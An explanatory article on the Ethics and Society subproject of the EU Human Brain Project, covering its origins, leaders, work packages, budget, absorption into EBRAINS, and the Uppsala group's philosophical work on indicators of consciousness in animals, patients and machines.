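# The Ethics and Society subproject of the EU Human Brain Project: structure and people

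## What was the Ethics and Society subproject, and what became of it?

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European research programme in neuroscience and computing. It ran from 1 October 2013 to 30 September 2023, according to Uppsala University's *Human Brain Project*, and more than 100 institutions took part. The European Union paid for it under its Flagship scheme, which gave very large grants to large consortia. Stahl and Bitsch (2023) count only three projects that ever received such a grant, in *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*. The HBP's scientists set out to build computing tools for brain research, such as digital atlases and simulations, and to use what they learned about brains to design new kinds of computers and robots.

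For most of its life the project had twelve subprojects. Changeux (2016), in *Modeling the Brain*, sorts them into four for neuroscience, six for infrastructure and two for support. The two support subprojects were Central Services, which handled budgets and contracts, and Ethics and Society (SP12), where the project itself funded the work of philosophers, social scientists and specialists in public engagement. Funding came in four phases: a 30-month Ramp-Up Phase, to March 2016, and then three Specific Grant Agreements, SGA1 (to March 2018), SGA2 (to March 2020) and SGA3 (to the end of the project). SP12 existed under that name until SGA3 began.

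### The idea behind it

SP12 worked within the framework of responsible research and innovation (RRI), which entered European research policy in the early 2010s. Many writers start from René von Schomberg's definition of RRI as a process in which researchers and society "become mutually responsive to each other", so that the results are ethically acceptable, sustainable and wanted. The Rome Declaration of 2014 defined it more loosely as the alignment of research with society's values, needs and expectations.

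Because neither formula tells a laboratory what to do in practice, SP12 adopted a more practical British version, the AREA framework, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had taken up for the research it funds. The letters stand for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Anticipating means working through several ways a line of research might turn out, including unintended ones, without trying to predict which is most likely. Reflecting means getting researchers to examine their own purposes and assumptions, and what they don't know. Engaging means involving people from outside, such as patients, citizens and companies. Acting means changing the research, or how the project runs it, in response to what the other steps reveal. The European Commission had its own version of RRI, built around themes it called keys: public engagement, open access, gender, ethics, science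 education and governance. The HBP worked on those as well, but not all of them within SP12. The central management handled gender and science education, for example.

RRI was a response to disappointment with earlier ethics research. The Human Genome Project had paid for research on its "ethical, legal and social implications" (ELSI), and by the 2010s many scholars believed that this research had been mediocre and had no visible effect on the project. That belief reflects ELSI's reputation rather than a measurement of its effects, and Stahl and Bitsch note that scholars still disagree on whether RRI is a new departure or a close relative of ELSI. Still, the reputation mattered to the people who planned SP12, who wanted ethics research that could change the science while it was under way.

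They also knew the problem that David Collingridge had described in 1981. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough to say which changes would be better. By the time there is evidence, people have built the technology into their equipment and habits, and changing it is slow and expensive. Starting early and staying for ten years was one way to work on both halves of the problem.

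### From Lausanne to the first grant

The plan for an ethics unit predates the project by three years. On 28 July 2010, at the first meeting in Lausanne to prepare a Flagship bid, then called the Human Brain Simulation Project, Jean-Pierre Changeux of the Institut Pasteur in Paris and Yadin Dudai of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot presented a "Society and Ethics Pillar". Its mission, as Changeux later reproduced it, was "to ensure upstream engagement of the project with its ethical and social aspects". The two men also worried that the public might see brain research as an intrusion on privacy and individuality, and that governments, armies, police forces, companies or criminals might misuse the results.

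Changeux then chaired a planning meeting at the Collège de France in Paris in 2011. In their preface to Bitsch's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), an anthology the team compiled for the project's final summit, Changeux and the philosopher Kathinka Evers stress that neuroscientists, and not only people from the humanities, had proposed the unit. Both speakers at the Lausanne presentation were neuroscientists, which supports this account.

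By November 2011 a small group of experts had settled on six goals, which match the work packages of the later SP12 almost one for one. In April 2012 the consortium argued in its pilot report that the HBP should follow a policy of "Responsible Innovation" and include a "far-reaching Society and Ethics Programme". The programme would fund academic research, make the project's scientists more aware of ethical questions and, above all, maintain a dialogue with civil society that took full account of disagreement.

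### People and work packages

Changeux and Evers, who works at Uppsala University, were the unit's first leaders. By 2016 Evers was leader and Changeux deputy. In their 2023 preface, they name Lars Klüver as deputy lead. Klüver, who also led SP12's public engagement, works for the Danish Board of Technology Foundation in Copenhagen, which organises public consultations on science and technology. The sociologist Nikolas Rose ran the Foresight Lab at King's College London. Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in Leicester led the work on ethics management and became the HBP's Ethics Director. *Shaping the ethical direction of the HBP for the public interest*, from the Commission's research news service CORDIS, also lists Evers as programme leader and Stahl as Ethics Director.

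EU projects divide their work into work packages, each with a budget and a named leader. Linnaeus University's *Human Brain Project* lists six for SP12 in the Ramp-Up Phase; there were five in SGA1.

| Ramp-Up Phase (2013–16) | SGA1 (2016–18) | Job | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Foresight Analyses and Researcher Awareness | Studies of plausible futures for HBP research | King's College London |
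| Researcher Awareness | Part of the foresight package | Discussion of social and ethical questions with HBP scientists | Uppsala University, then shared with King's |
| Conceptual and Philosophical Issues | Neuroethics and Philosophical Analyses | Analysis of concepts such as simulation and consciousness | Uppsala University, with the Institut Pasteur |
| The Public, Dialogue and Engagement | Public Engagement and Communication | Citizen consultations and meetings with outside experts | Danish Board of Technology Foundation |
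| Governance and Regulation | Ethics Management | At first, support for two ethics committees; later, procedures and compliance records | Linnaeus University, then De Montfort University |
| Scientific Coordination | Scientific Coordination | Running SP12 and linking it to the other subprojects | The subproject's leaders |

The last column leaves out some inconsistencies in the record. Linnaeus University, in Sweden, says that it led Governance and Regulation, with the Karolinska Institute, Cambridge and Harvard Medical School as partners. Changeux instead lists the group's head, Abdul Mohammed, under Karolinska, and in 2016 he still described the group as in charge of "action". He also lists researcher awareness with the Uppsala philosophers after it had formally merged with foresight.

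### The revolt of 2014

In July 2014, nine months after the launch, several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission asking for changes to the HBP's management and scientific aims. Some did not believe the project could simulate a human brain within ten years, as promised, and some feared it would take money from the rest of neuroscience. Others objected to the "bottom-up" modelling preferred by Henry Markram, the project's founder, in which researchers build a simulation from detailed biological data instead of starting from a theory of what the brain does. Some also objected that the same people had power over both the scientific direction and the management.

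A mediation followed, and the Commission's first annual review reached similar conclusions. The HBP restored cognitive and systems neuroscience as a subproject, agreed to combine its six computing platforms into one infrastructure, and separated scientific direction from management. The Commission and the national research councils gained a larger say. According to Stahl and Bitsch, the project was from then on clearly about building a research infrastructure, which is a more modest aim than simulating a brain and one that a project can deliver.

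SP12 had not caused the quarrel, but it changed too. The Commission now wanted more assurance that every laboratory was following the law and the ethical rules, so the small Governance and Regulation package grew into Ethics Management, and the two early ethics committees merged into a single Ethics Advisory Board of outside experts. The Human Brain Project's *SP 12 Ethics and Society* (2015), the consortium's draft text for the agreement that would govern the later phases, still gave the unit a wider role, calling it the "hub" of RRI in the HBP. It also promised a report of "opinions" every year, eight in all over four further grants. There was no fourth grant, and the team eventually published three Opinions.

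### The money

In the Ramp-Up Phase SP12 had about 3 million euros out of an overall core cost of 72.5 million, or 4.1 per cent. In SGA1 it had about 4 million out of 89 million, or 4.5 per cent. The rise looks small as a share, but SGA1 was also six months shorter, so SP12's yearly budget went from 1.2 million euros to 2 million. (Changeux's slides put 4 million against the year 2017 alone. That is probably the two-year sum under the wrong label.)

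Later figures differ a little. Evers and Lise Bitsch, in their introduction to a booklet of the team's publications for the Human Brain Project (2023), give a figure of about 5 per cent of the budget. EBRAINS, the organisation that took over the HBP's infrastructure, gives a range of 3 to 5 per cent. Some of the difference may come from using different budget totals. The Commission paid only 54 million of the 72.5 million in the first phase, and SP12's 3 million would be 5.6 per cent of the Commission's contribution.

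Sources also differ on the Human Brain Project's total budget. The Danish Board of Technology's *Public engagement in the Human Brain Project* gives over 1 billion euros, the figure in the early headlines. Stahl and Bitsch give a core budget of more than 400 million, with national and other funding to be added. If the base is 400 million, the subproject's share of 3 to 5 per cent would be 12 to 20 million euros over ten years, which is a lot of money for philosophers and sociologists but not for a Flagship.

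### Was it unique?

People who worked in SP12 tend to describe the HBP's inclusion of ethics and social science research as unusual. Changeux and Evers write that all other large brain projects include ethics "as a regulatory activity, not as research". Evers and Bitsch call the HBP "unique" among the big brain initiatives for having had the social sciences and humanities in its core research from the start. SP12's own social scientists said they knew of no big science project of any kind with such an integrated set-up.

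The social scientists did at least test their claim by comparing the Human Brain Project with the Graphene Flagship, which develops uses for a form of carbon one atom thick. The Commission chose both Flagships together and launched both in October 2013, so neither the funder nor the scheme can explain the differences between them. The Graphene Flagship handled ethics in its management work package, alongside law, finance and administration. Its advisory council dealt mostly with intellectual property and partnerships. Its nearest equivalent to research on society was a work package on health and the environment, in which nanoscientists looked for toxic effects of graphene and technical ways to avoid them.

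That shows the Commission did not require Flagships to have a subproject like SP12. It is weaker evidence of how unusual SP12 was, because graphene doesn't raise questions about consciousness or the privacy of hospital brain scans, and one would expect a graphene project to hire fewer philosophers.

The phrase "not as research" looks too sweeping for the other brain initiatives, which also had ethicists. In their introduction to Bitsch's anthology, Bitsch and Arleen Salles describe years of collaboration with neuroethics teams at other large brain initiatives. The anthology's outside contributors include Karen Rommelfanger, who had worked on neuroethics with the BRAIN Initiative in the United States. The HBP's people can fairly claim only that their project gave philosophy and social science a subproject of their own, with a fixed place in the core budget, and funded it for ten years. Changeux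 and Evers give no ethics budgets for the other initiatives, so it is hard to say how large the difference was.

SP12 was part of the HBP from the start, but much of the science predated the project. The Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which supplied part of the brain simulation work, and the Manchester computing project SpiNNaker both dated from 2005. The ethicists joined when the grant began, about eight years into that research.

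### The end of SP12

In April 2020, with the start of SGA3, the HBP replaced its twelve subprojects with nine work packages and focused almost entirely on the infrastructure it would leave behind. Work Package 9, for responsible research and innovation (RRI), succeeded SP12. Bitsch of the Danish Board of Technology Foundation led it, with Salles of Uppsala as deputy. The package had five tasks. Bitsch led coordination, Salles led neuroethics and engagement, and Stahl led two tasks, one on RRI and one on ethics coordination and communication. Karin Grasenick led the fifth, on gender and diversity, which moved in from the central management.

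The rest of the ethics work went elsewhere in the project. Stahl (2021), in *RRI in the HBP*, maps where it landed. Each of the three scientific work packages got one task:

- in Work Package 1, the social and ethical effects of personalised brain models;
- in Work Package 2, neuroethics and the philosophy of cognition and consciousness;
- in Work Package 3, the ethics and philosophy of artificial intelligence and of models inspired by biology.

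Data protection and compliance went to an infrastructure work package, together with a task on "inclusive community building", which the Danes were also to lead, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Human Brain Project*. Support for the Ethics Advisory Board went to the work package for project governance. This brought the total to eleven tasks in six of the nine work packages. The team was still represented in the project's leadership through the leader of Work Package 9, who had a seat on the Science and Infrastructure Board.

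The HBP dissolved every subproject in 2020, so the break-up of SP12 is not in itself evidence of its success or failure. Evers and Bitsch call it "a sign of success" because, they argue, it could only have come about through good collaboration across the whole project. Their view has some merit, since a philosopher with a task inside a neuroscience work package is closer to the science than one who visits from another subproject, and the neuroscientists had to make room for the task. That year the project also lost the Foresight Lab at King's, which had been part of it since 2013.

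### What EBRAINS kept

EBRAINS is the name of both the infrastructure and the Belgian non-profit body that runs it. That body took over the coordination of the HBP in 2021 and won a place on the European Union's roadmap for research infrastructures the same year. Unlike a project, it relies on national nodes to provide the services, and most of the money goes from each member state straight to its own node. So there was no longer a large central budget from which to set aside 4 or 5 per cent for ethics.

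The HBP's ethicists anticipated this. Stahl's slides already include the heading "Responsibility by Design", the team's term for building responsible practice into the infrastructure's rules and tools so that it would continue after the people who had argued for it left. In practice, the team worked on a vision statement, a toolkit and a plan for a committee.

A task force under EBRAINS's chief executive wrote the organisation's *Ethics and Society Vision*. Six of the nine task force members named in the document came from the HBP's ethics team, including Evers, Stahl, Klüver and Bitsch. The document commits EBRAINS to aims such as promoting human rights, talking with patients and marginalised groups, and anticipating the consequences of its research, but sets no budget or deadline for them. The firmest promise, at the end, is to create an Ethics and Society Committee and an Ethics and Society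 Service.

The toolkit was a website for researchers who would use EBRAINS, with sections on public engagement, data governance, neuroethics, and equality, diversity and inclusion. Its makers kept "RRI" out of the title because they thought the term would mean nothing to neuroscientists. Each section opens with a short video set in the future, in which a researcher makes an advance that leads to an awkward situation and the viewer has to decide what to do. In the data governance video, the viewer has to weigh protecting people's data against the need for discovery. Each video is followed by a quiz with no wrong answers, then links to further reading and training. Some colleagues found the common format too narrow and withdrew.

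Stahl and Bitsch report that, as of March 2023, they had no clear agreement with EBRAINS to put the toolkit on its website. They had tried presenting it as one of the infrastructure's "services", but EBRAINS wanted purely technical ones. Nobody had confirmed who would keep the contents up to date. Demand from users was also limited, and fewer than half of those who applied for the related training courses typically attended.

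Money was the larger obstacle. The Commission opened a follow-on call under Horizon Europe, its current research programme, with funds earmarked for developing EBRAINS. Stahl and Bitsch report that the call contained very little about ethical and social issues and did not mention RRI, so EBRAINS could spend only a very limited part of the money on such work. They had an obvious interest in the matter, but theirs is a plain statement about a public document. The call's neglect of these issues is striking because the Commission had funded SP12 and its successor for ten years.

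EBRAINS had set up the committee by May 2024, with members including Hervé Chneiweiss, a neuroscientist at the French research agency CNRS, and Karin Jongsma of University Medical Center Utrecht (EBRAINS, 2024). EBRAINS (2025) lists eight members a year later, including Chneiweiss and Jongsma. Among the newer members were Judy Illes, a leading neuroethicist from Canada, and Inga Ulnicane, who had worked on the misuse of research in the HBP's ethics team. On its *Ethics & Society* web page, EBRAINS describes the committee's job as ensuring "that structures are in place" for dealing with ethical and social concerns, almost the same words it had used for the task force. In December 2025 the page also offered the vision, online training and a gender equality plan. It did not mention the promised Ethics and Society Service or the toolkit, which remains on a site belonging to the Danish Board of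 Technology, where Nordfalk had developed it.

The committee's most visible work so far is a guide, published in March 2026, for people who buy headbands, earbuds and games that record brain signals. *Mind Your Mind* (Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues, 2026) explains what such devices can and can't detect. It also gives readers a checklist for the small print, including whether the data stay on the device and whether refusing to share them disables the product. It advises against using the technology to boost the performance of healthy children. Its nine authors include seven of the eight committee members of 2025, as well as Grasenick, who had run the HBP's work on gender and diversity.

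The International Brain Initiative, which links the world's large brain projects, helped with the guide. According to its *Neuroethics Working Group*, the group is led by Marcello Ienca, who also sits on the EBRAINS committee, and Chneiweiss belongs to both. On 20 March the two organisations held a public webinar on the same subject as part of Brain Awareness Week (EBRAINS, 2026). EBRAINS has also endorsed a European charter on the responsible development of neurotechnology. All of this is advice to the public and policymakers about products that other people make, whereas the HBP paid SP12's researchers to focus on the project's own science.

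## What did the Uppsala philosophers contribute?

The philosophy in SP12 came mainly from the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala University in Sweden. Kathinka Evers, who led the whole subproject, works on the philosophy of mind and what brain research can add to it. Uppsala University also lists her as an honorary professor at the Universidad Central de Chile. Michele Farisco studies consciousness in brain-injured patients and in machines. During the project he also belonged to Biogem, a genetics institute in southern Italy, and he has stayed at the Uppsala centre since the HBP ended. Arleen Salles also had a post in the neuroethics programme of the Centro de Investigaciones Filosóficas in Buenos Aires. She wrote about human identity and about what philosophers can do inside a large science project. Manuel Guerrero covered human rights and dual use, and dual use was also the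 subject of one of the team's Opinions.

### Fundamental neuroethics

In 2002 the philosopher Adina Roskies divided neuroethics into two parts, and many writers still use this division. The ethics of neuroscience covers what people may do with brain science, for example whether an employer may see a job applicant's brain scan. The neuroscience of ethics is the study of what happens in the brain when someone makes a moral judgement.

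Evers instead divides neuroethics into applied and fundamental branches. Applied neuroethics applies ethical principles to practical problems, much like Roskies's ethics of neuroscience. Fundamental neuroethics examines underlying concepts, such as consciousness, freedom, responsibility and human identity, and what brain data can establish about them. It covers far more than moral judgement, and its method is to analyse concepts, although it draws on experiments.

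The group justifies its place in the HBP by arguing that the practical questions depend on the fundamental ones. In *Neuroethics and Philosophy in Responsible Research and Innovation*, Salles, Evers and Farisco (2018) illustrate this with the fear that brain implants will make people less human. An applied ethicist would ask about risk and consent, but the fear rests on an idea of what makes us human, and people's ideas about that differ and are often muddled. If what makes us human is a fixed trait located in the brain, a device that alters the brain could damage that trait.

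Salles and her co-authors prefer another view, based on Jean-Pierre Changeux's theory of how brains develop. Genes set the limits, and within them experience strengthens some connections between neurons and eliminates others. On this account, being human is a long process of exchange between a brain and its surroundings. An implant would be one more influence on something that was always changing, and the useful question would be whether it helps or disrupts the exchange.

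The example works because the dispute is about a concept. Much of applied ethics does not involve such disputes. A hospital, for example, can write decent rules for storing scans without a theory of human nature. Salles and colleagues accept that applied work can be thoughtful and matters a good deal, but they object to the habit of treating philosophy as a stock of ethical theories to consult once the science is finished.

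### What would it mean to simulate a brain?

Simulation was the concept that mattered most to the early HBP. Evers examined it with the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai, who had helped to plan the ethics unit. Their paper *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* appeared in the journal *Neuron* in October 2014, three months after the open letter against the project.

Dudai and Evers start by noting that "simulation" has different meanings and aims in different disciplines. An engineer who simulates a bridge wants to know whether it will hold, so a correct prediction is enough. A neuroscientist usually wants to understand how the brain produces what it does, and a model could reproduce a brain's activity quite accurately yet be just as hard to understand. So a promise to simulate the brain means little without a stated purpose and a way to tell whether the simulation has worked.

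They also asked whether a brain can be simulated apart from a body. The group returned to this question ten years later in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024), which explained why the body matters. To learn anything, a system has to prefer some stimuli to others. In animals, these preferences come from the body, through hunger, pain, pleasure and the need to stay alive. What a person does and encounters also shapes their brain for years after birth. A computer copy of every neuron in an adult brain would still lack much of what makes a brain work unless it also had a body and a world to interact with.

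This is a good argument against a complete simulation, but not against more modest models. Farisco and colleagues say that a model can be adequate without every detail, depending on what it is for. The HBP's scientists also already knew that bodies mattered, since the project had a robotics subproject from the start that connected brain models to simulated bodies. The HBP did move away from the complete simulation after the revolt of 2014, but so many critics were pressing for this that it would be hard to isolate the effect of one philosophical paper.

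### Six indicators of consciousness

The group's most substantial work is on consciousness, and some of it was done with Cyriel Pennartz, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam who also worked in the HBP. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers asked how anyone could tell whether an animal or a machine is conscious. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019) starts from human experience, which draws on several senses, has a place and a time, is about something, forms a single scene, and stays stable while we move our eyes.

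They then ask what such experience is for. Reflexes and habits do not need it, because a single stimulus can trigger them. A complicated decision requires an animal to consider many things at once, including obstacles, effort, distance and likely rewards. They propose that consciousness gives the animal a quick survey of its whole situation. If so, an animal with this survey should behave in ways that one without it would not, and researchers can look for those behaviours and the brain systems behind them.

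| Indicator | What researchers look for | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour and model-based learning | Action that depends on an expected result and on an internal model of the surroundings | New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food |
| Brain anatomy and physiology | A cortex and thalamus, or structures that do the same work | Birds lack a layered cortex but have comparable circuits and sleep states |
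| Psychometrics and metacognitive judgement | Human-like detection of stimuli, together with a judgement about what was perceived | Monkeys can press a key to signal that they saw nothing |
| Episodic memory | Memory of what happened, where and when | Scrub jays remember which food they hid, where, and how long ago |
| Illusions and multistable perception | Perception that departs from the stimulus or flips between two readings | Mice react when someone grabs a rubber tail that they have come to treat as their own |
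| Visuospatial behaviour | Treating objects as fixed in place while the animal itself moves | Rats ignore a familiar object until someone moves it |

To test for goal-directed behaviour, for example, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then lets it eat its fill of that food. The rat soon stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but carries on if it was pressing out of habit. The illusions test for interpretation, one of the features of experience on the list, because an animal can only misperceive a stimulus if its brain is interpreting the input.

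The evidence for the last indicator includes the behaviour of Helen, a rhesus monkey who had lost nearly all of her primary visual cortex. Helen could cross a room full of obstacles and catch passing flies. But when she found a piece of black tape stuck to the floor, she tried to pick it up, wandered off, saw it again and tried again, as though it were new each time. She could steer by vision but seemed to have no stable picture of the room.

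None of the six proves that an animal is conscious. Monkeys with similar damage can point to a stimulus more often than expected by chance while signalling that they have not seen it, so good detection is not enough. Even the "not seen" response can become a habit, or the animal may choose it because it brings a larger reward. Fish fall for some illusions even though they have no cortex. Pennartz and colleagues therefore want researchers to combine the evidence into a graded score, like the Glasgow Coma Scale that doctors use for unresponsive patients. A low score would not rule out consciousness.

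The list's weak point is that all of it starts from human experience, as the three authors acknowledge. Six indicators that agree are stronger evidence than one, but they could all miss a kind of consciousness that doesn't work as a survey of the world. The list is most convincing for mammals and birds, whose brains and problems resemble ours.

### Patients who cannot respond

Doctors face the same difficulty with some people. They usually test for consciousness at the bedside by asking a patient to raise an arm or say a name, but a conscious patient who can't move will fail. A doctor can instead scan the patient's brain while asking them to imagine a movement and then a place, and see whether the brain activity differs. Even if it does, the activity might occur without awareness.

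In a follow-up with nearly the same title, *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, the group proposed using the six indicators for patients with disorders of consciousness. An indicator is evidence for the doctor to weigh, whereas "criterion" suggests a clear threshold, and a patient who falls below it may seem to have no experience to protect.

Much of the animal evidence comes from movement, though, such as crows making hooks, monkeys pressing keys and rats exploring. To help a patient who can't move, clinicians would need versions of these tests that work through brain recordings, and they would need to check each version on people who can say what they experience.

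Farisco had already proposed a more radical change. His Intrinsic Consciousness Theory holds that the brain's spontaneous activity is a basic form of consciousness, even when the person isn't aware of anything. The unconscious would then be an unaware kind of consciousness, possibly with some faint feeling. Salles and colleagues conclude from this that hospitals that reserve resources for patients with signs of awareness may be neglecting the abilities and needs of other patients.

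One can agree that unaware patients deserve better care without accepting Farisco's theory. The theory also fits poorly with the indicators, because Pennartz, Farisco and Evers use "consciousness" and "awareness" interchangeably, while acknowledging that the theory separates them. This is a little embarrassing for a group that offered the HBP clearer concepts, and readers have to check which sense each paper uses before comparing conclusions.

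### From brains to machines

In 2019 Pennartz and colleagues judged that neural networks and agile robots did not yet show signs of consciousness. They distrusted short conversational tests and recommended observing machines over time for improvisation and spontaneous problem-solving, as biologists observe animals.

The following year, in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Salles, Evers and Farisco pointed out that AI researchers anthropomorphize in their own technical vocabulary, especially in brain-inspired AI, and argued that this can distort both the science and the ethical debate. For example, a "neuron" in an artificial network is a mathematical function, much simpler than the living cell. Other writers had worried about members of the public who treat robots as people.

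The 2024 paper by Farisco and colleagues gives the group's fullest answer on whether a machine could be conscious. They rule out a copy of human consciousness at the present stage of AI but leave open some other kind, which they expect to be difficult to build and to describe. They start from what neuroscientists know about the brain and ask which features AI lacks. These include spontaneous activity that is more than noise, emotions that give information a value, a body, and a long development among other people. AI also lacks "ignition", the sudden surge of brain activity about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, when a person becomes conscious of it.

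They also describe four stages of consciousness, from the minimal kind they attribute to rats to the reflective kind that children develop after age three. They write that current AI might reach the minimal stage and perhaps parts of the next. They define the minimal stage by what an organism can do, such as forming representations, storing them and using them to approach or avoid things. A robot could do all of that without feeling anything, which is presumably why they recommend not using the same word for humans and machines for now.

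Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2024), writing with robotics and computing researchers, warn against an "analytical fallacy" in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*. Someone commits it by taking an unproven theory of consciousness, measuring what the theory says consciousness is, and concluding that they have found consciousness. Integrated Information Theory, for instance, equates consciousness with a certain kind of integrated information. A high reading on a machine would show that the machine integrates information, but it would show consciousness only if the theory were true, which needs separate evidence.

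The paper then suggests its own conditions. A system is aware if it can process information and intentionally use it for its goals. If it can also attach value to the information, it has subjective experience. The second condition seems open to the paper's own warning, because many programs assign values to outcomes and nobody has shown that they feel anything. Farisco narrows the claim in a blog post about the paper, saying that the needs that matter for experience are emotionally charged. That helps, but the difficulty then becomes whether a machine can have emotions.

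### Is it a scientific question at all?

The 2024 paper came out of the EU project CAVAA. Klingvall explains in *How to understand artificial consciousness on a conceptual level* (2025) that the project aims to develop artificial awareness. Evers has meanwhile become openly doubtful about the wider effort to develop it. In *Artificial Consciousness*, the slides for a talk, Evers asks why anyone should "invest public funding in this research".

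Evers gives her reasons in a dispute with the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews, which Pär Segerdahl recounts in the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *Artificial consciousness* blog series. Birch and Andrews imagine a robot rat with a neuron-for-neuron copy of a rat's brain. It passes every test for pain that a real rat passes, so they think it would be inconsistent to accept the evidence for one and reject it for the other. Evers replies that the real rat is alive, which is the difference that matters if consciousness depends on life.

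Evers is right that the charge of inconsistency fails if life is essential to consciousness, but whether it is essential remains open. Every conscious thing we know of is alive, but that doesn't settle the question, because until recently there were only living things to examine. Evers also says that conscious AI has no more empirical support than the idea that volcanoes experience their eruptions. This may be fair as a remark about direct evidence, but it is a weaker reason to stop asking whether AI could be conscious, because her own group has listed brain functions that machines partly share, and nobody has made such a list for volcanoes.

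In a 2026 essay she examines why people hope to create a conscious machine. Some may enjoy the thought of taking the place they once gave to God. Others hope the machine would apply human values and protect us, but human values have also led people to exclude and kill one another, and a machine modelled on us might do the same.

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, object to demanding that a machine share the brain's mechanisms. They argue that scientists don't know which mechanisms produce consciousness and can't read those of a large language model from its code. Scientists infer human mental processes from behaviour, and Palminteri and Wu argue that they should do the same for machines. The objection applies only partly to Farisco and colleagues, who use the brain as a benchmark and say that its mechanisms may not be necessary. But a machine that works differently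 from the brain would still score low on that benchmark, however it behaves.

Farisco and Evers make a strong reply, based on what they and others call the gaming problem. Companies train language models on human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Palminteri and Wu answer an older objection, about an imaginary machine with every reply stored in advance, by saying that nobody could build it. That answer doesn't work against the gaming problem, because language models exist. As a remedy, Farisco and Evers propose combining five approaches, based on life, the human brain, other animals, theories of consciousness and lists of indicators. These approaches don't all agree, however. A machine might meet the criteria drawn from theories of consciousness but not those drawn from life, and somebody would still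 have to decide which count for more.

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) make a different criticism in *Just aware enough*. They borrow from the Uppsala account of awareness but want to detach it from consciousness. On their definition, a swarm of firefighting drones can be more or less aware of its surroundings, and engineers can measure how well it picks up and uses information without deciding whether it feels anything. This concept is probably more useful for designing and checking machines, but it doesn't help answer whether a machine can suffer, the question Evers and colleagues call "the elephant in the room".

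### Work with other brain projects

Salles took the group's approach outside Europe through the Global Neuroethics Working Group, formed in 2016 to connect ethicists from the world's large brain projects. In 2018 she was among the authors of its list of questions for neuroscientists, published in *Neuron*. There are five:

- How might a neuroscientific account of a disease affect patients and society, for example through stigma?
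- What ethical standards apply to collecting brain tissue and data, and how do they differ between countries?
- What moral significance do the neural systems that scientists grow or build in laboratories have?
- How could interventions in the brain affect a person's autonomy?
- Where might a technology end up in use outside the laboratory?

Scientists from different countries can discuss the list before they agree on any answers. The question about laboratory-grown neural systems is close to the Uppsala group's subject, because researchers will need some indicator of consciousness to judge whether a cluster of living neurons matters morally.

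### Did the neuroscientists do anything differently?

The group bases its own case on three examples from the 2018 paper by Salles and colleagues: human identity, consciousness and poverty. The poverty example shows most clearly how a choice of words can affect research. Some studies find that children who grow up poor differ from others in brain development and behaviour. A scientist can call the difference a deficit or an adaptation to hard conditions. Calling it a deficit may add to the stigma poor people already face. Neither word makes clear whether the change is reversible, or what "reversible" would mean.

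These are sensible points, and a neuroscientist who took them seriously might design a study differently. The paper explains what philosophy could offer, but it doesn't describe an HBP experiment or model that changed as a result. Salles and Farisco returned to the subject in 2020 in *Of Ethical Frameworks and Neuroethics in Big Neuroscience Projects*, a response to an American report that had called for closer ties between neuroethics and the US BRAIN Initiative. Again writing as insiders, they presented the HBP as a project with experience of such ties.

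The joint paper with Pennartz comes closer to showing that the philosophers influenced the science. It contains specific advice for experimenters who let an animal report "not seen": they should reward that answer as well as the others, and check that the animal isn't giving it out of habit. Pennartz's own laboratory was already collecting preliminary data on whether rodents can use such an option. The paper has three authors, so it is impossible to tell how much of the advice came from the philosophers.

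## What did the King's College and Danish groups do?

Two groups in SP12 were responsible for getting HBP scientists to talk with outsiders. The Foresight Lab at King's College London studied where the project's research might lead over the next three to ten years. The Danish Board of Technology organised meetings where experts and ordinary citizens could say what they thought of that research.

Nikolas Rose, who led the Lab, had done similar work on synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. Christine Aicardi had been writing a sociological history of Francis Crick's work on the brain, and Michael Reinsborough had studied technology assessment at Arizona State University. The three wrote the Lab's first reports. Tara Mahfoud and Saheli Datta Burton worked with them on dual use and on trust in medical AI, and Mahfoud also studied how the HBP's scientists collaborated.

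The Danish Board is a non-profit foundation that succeeded a public body advising the Danish parliament on technology. Lise Bitsch, a senior project manager at the Board, wrote up its first citizen meetings. In the HBP's last three years, Lars Klüver, its head of public engagement, tried to build a community around EBRAINS in which clinicians, companies and civil society groups would share responsibility with the scientists. In his essay for Bitsch's anthology, he admits that nobody could tell how well this would succeed.

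### How the Lab worked

The Lab began each of its three main reports by reading and by interviewing leading scientists. The Lab and the Danish Board then held at least two webinars for 25 to 35 invited people, and the Lab recorded and analysed the debates. After workshops with HBP researchers and outsiders, the Lab wrote its report, with recommendations for the project's directors.

For the Human Brain Project's *Foresight report on future medicine*, the researchers also wrote short stories set in the near future, which appear in an annex under the headings of data sharing and disease signatures. The stories opened the discussion at a seminar that, according to the Danish Board of Technology, the two groups ran together in October 2014. Participants argued about how plausible each story was and which design decisions would make a good or bad ending more likely. The Lab kept using fiction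 and later worked with science fiction writers.

The King's College group didn't use the same method every time. By 2015 the Commission's review had already laid down what the HBP should become, so Rose, Aicardi and Reinsborough (2015) took that plan as the scenario for their *Foresight report on Future Neuroscience* and asked what could go wrong with it.

### Medicine, neuroscience and robots

The medicine report (March 2015) covered the HBP's plan to link patient records from many hospitals and search them for "disease signatures", patterns that might identify a brain disease more accurately than its symptoms do. Patients had not necessarily agreed to this use of their records, and European data law was about to change. People broadly supported the use of their data for medical research, but less so if private owners would benefit. The Lab concluded that the project would have to win the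 trust of clinicians and patient groups as well as use good security software. SP12's Opinion on data protection took up some of the Lab's advice, including formally assessing the privacy risks and approaching groups such as Alzheimer Europe.

The neuroscience report (December 2015) is mostly about why brain researchers find it hard to share data and models. One reason is that universities reward people for writing papers, so somebody who spends years cleaning and labelling other people's data gets little credit for it. Rose and colleagues wanted the HBP to find ways of rewarding such curators, as well as "bridge scientists" who connect separate specialities.

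They also warned that the infrastructure could narrow the science. The simulation team planned to spend five years on the mouse brain and five on the human brain, filling gaps with data from other animals. Much of the "mouse" data came from rats. A database built for this purpose might have little room for things that don't fit it well, such as how brain connections change with experience. The warning came while the platform's designers could still act on it.

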